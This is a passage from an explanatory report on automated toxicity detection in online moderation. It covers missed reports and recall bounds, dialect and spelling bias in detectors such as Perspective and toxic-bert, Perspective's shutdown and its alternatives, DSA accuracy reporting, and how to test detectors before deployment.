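Platforms also fail to act on many reports. For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, reported 301 items to five large platforms. Its lawyers had judged every item very likely to be illegal. The platforms removed 44% after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. HateAid chose the cases itself and does not present them as representative.

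In 2024 TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the clearly illegal items written in "algospeak", which here includes emojis and non-Roman characters used to get around filters. By comparison, it gave no decision on 21% of all items reported over the whole project. According to HateAid, TikTok says software checks each report first and a person reviews it if the software finds no violation. A disguised comment that the software misses should therefore still reach a person, but the missing decisions suggest that this often didn't happen.

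Reports can also show that a detector is doing worse than its operators think. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that every confirmed report of a comment the detector left up is a known miss. Recall can therefore be no higher than

comments correctly caught / (comments correctly caught + confirmed reports).

Suppose the site in the example correctly catches 17,100 toxic comments and moderators confirm reports of 2,400 others that it missed. Recall is then at most 87.7%, short of the 90% target, and any missed comments that readers didn't report would lower it further. A small number of reports wouldn't prove that the detector had met the target, because readers may not have reported what they saw. If moderators also note which of the confirmed comments contain altered spelling, the site learns the minimum number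 of misspelled toxic comments it missed.

An account's history can reveal things that a single comment can't, such as that the writer reposted a blocked comment seconds later in a different spelling. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Perspective for scoring text without considering who wrote it, whom it was about or what came before. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat. It may be a danger sign if it comes from an unknown adult, but not if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

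Account history doesn't help with new accounts, and it can make earlier mistakes worse. If a detector often wrongly flags a particular dialect, people who write in it will look like repeat offenders. A site can reduce this risk by counting only violations that a person has confirmed.

### Harmless writing in unusual spelling

The evidence of wrongful flags is strongest for African American English. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues, found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in this dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its probable dialect.

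Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular open detector called toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the tweets in African American English and 0.15 for the others. At every threshold except the extremes, the detector flagged a larger share of the tweets in African American English. A minority of high-scoring tweets probably caused much of the gap in the averages, since the median tweet in African American English scored only about 0.05.

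Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, although some may not have been, and used another model to identify the dialects. The two groups also differed in vocabulary, grammar and probably subject. Spellings such as "dat" for "that" may have contributed to the higher scores, but the averages can't show how much.

Hindi written in Latin letters, which has no single standard spelling, causes a different problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but in romanised Hindi and Arabic they still distinguished harmful from harmless sentences little better than chance. Measuring only the false-alarm rate can hide this failure, because a detector that flags almost nothing in a language will also raise few false alarms.

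There seems to be no published measurement of how often detectors wrongly flag second-language writers or people with dyslexia because of their spelling. For second-language writers, there is only indirect evidence. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that some misspellings reveal a writer's first language, such as "de" for "the", which is typical of Spanish speakers. A detector that reacted to such a spelling would therefore affect one group of writers more than others.

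Unusual spelling may not always count against these writers, since misspellings made one of Gröndahl's classifiers more lenient. Each system needs its own test.

### The end of Perspective

Many sites will soon have to choose a new system. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. The company says AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

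At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues list the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb among its users. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw also names Reddit in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, and says such sites used Perspective to help moderators choose which comments to review.

Some forum owners are moving to general-purpose language models. On the Discourse support forum, owners who asked how to replace the Perspective plugin were told to use Discourse's AI and automation features. One wrote that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community, and another replied that this model was several versions out of date. These messages come from only a few owners and may not reflect what most sites have chosen.

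The alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues examined have drawbacks of their own:

- Detoxify is open and free, but it covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. It learned from Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its name for the latest model always points to the current version, so the model can change without any change on the customer's side.
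- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let an operator define harmful content in the prompt. Results then depend on the wording, and operators seldom keep careful records of which prompt they used.

A site can't simply keep its old threshold when it changes detectors, because scores from different detectors aren't equivalent. If the new detector is a language model that returns only a label, there is no score to compare with a threshold.

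### How Perspective's errors spread

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, of which 18 were critiques. Of the other 223 papers, 83 evaluated it as a detector, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter training data.

Perspective's mistakes affected the findings of the studies of online discussions that used it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's scores had an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgments of incivility at any threshold. A study that used those scores to measure incivility would have misclassified many tweets.

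Developers who used Perspective to filter training data removed the text it flagged, so their models never learned from it. Perspective wrongly flagged a disproportionate amount of African American English and of writing by and about LGBTQ people, so filtering disproportionately removed both. Vasserman told Tech Brew that removing too much text about frequently harassed groups could leave a model unable to discuss them, or lead it to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as toxic.

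Some researchers then used Perspective to evaluate the finished models. If Perspective missed a misspelled insult, a filter would leave that insult in the training data, and the evaluation would miss it again if the model repeated it. Models trained on Perspective's labels could get better results by copying its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs, so Perspective's many known faults don't show that it was worse than the other tools.

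Researchers have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, so others can compare them with the scores of new detectors. But the archive can't replace Perspective in matched-pair tests, which also need scores for newly altered text.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish reports on their moderation. Article 15 requires these reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to break the accuracy figures down by official language.

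Since July 2025, companies have had to use a common template for their DSA transparency reports. In the text that Lexaris publishes, the template calls for each moderation system's accuracy, precision and recall, and an explanation of how the company calculated them. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives late February 2026 as the deadline for the first reports. The largest platforms must report twice a year and other services at least once.

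Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first reports, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a moderation system. YouTube reported that its systems were right 98.9% of the time, yet they caught almost none of the content they should have caught. In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that accuracy in this literal sense is unsuitable when one class is much rarer than the other, and that the Act's vague wording allows inadequate reporting.

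The figures are also hard to compare, because the rules do not specify how companies must measure accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that a company could count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct. Many people never appeal, however, and platforms reversed about 30% of the roughly 165 million moderation decisions that users contested in the Act's first two years. Recall is harder to measure, because a company has to examine a sample of what it left up as well as what it removed. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the information published so far under the accuracy rule "essentially meaningless".

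The breakdown by language was incomplete too. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered 7, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

The template has no field for accuracy on altered spelling, and no transparency report seems to give such a figure. The EU's first report on systemic risks comes closest. According to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms*, that report lists automated detection of emojis used as code for illegal activity, such as drug sales, among the measures platforms take. Companies could voluntarily add figures on spelling, since the template includes a request to describe, where possible, how error rates vary between groups.

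### What to test before deployment

A site should decide in advance how many extra misses and false alarms it will accept, and then test the whole system, including any software that cleans the text and the threshold that it will actually use. The test should contain:

- Matched pairs of toxic and harmless comments. The tester should score both versions on the same day, and the originals twice. The results should show how many comments crossed the threshold in each direction.
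- Misspellings that people have written. Moderators can collect them from confirmed reports, and public collections such as NoisyHate contain others. Some readers should check that they can understand the altered comments without seeing the originals. The tester should also keep a few kinds of alteration out of the training data, to see how the detector handles new ones.
- Harmless text in unusual spelling, such as dialect, essays by language learners, writing by people with dyslexia who agree to share it, uncommon surnames, and educational posts with words like "seggs". Scoring a version in standard spelling as well separates the effect of spelling from that of subject and vocabulary. People familiar with each kind of writing should check the labels.
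- A fixed set of comments to score again after every change to the model, prompt, threshold or cleaning software. The site should also rescore it regularly in between, in case the supplier has retrained the model without notice. Each new round needs some recent misspellings too.

Detecting a small change in false alarms takes far more comments than detecting a large change in recall. With 100 misspelled toxic comments, a measured recall of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 90%. But if a corrector adds false alarms on 0.1% of harmless comments, a test of 1,000 harmless comments will produce one new false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests will produce none. A site would need to test about 3,000 harmless comments and find no new false alarms to be 95% confident that the true increase is below 0.1 percentage points.
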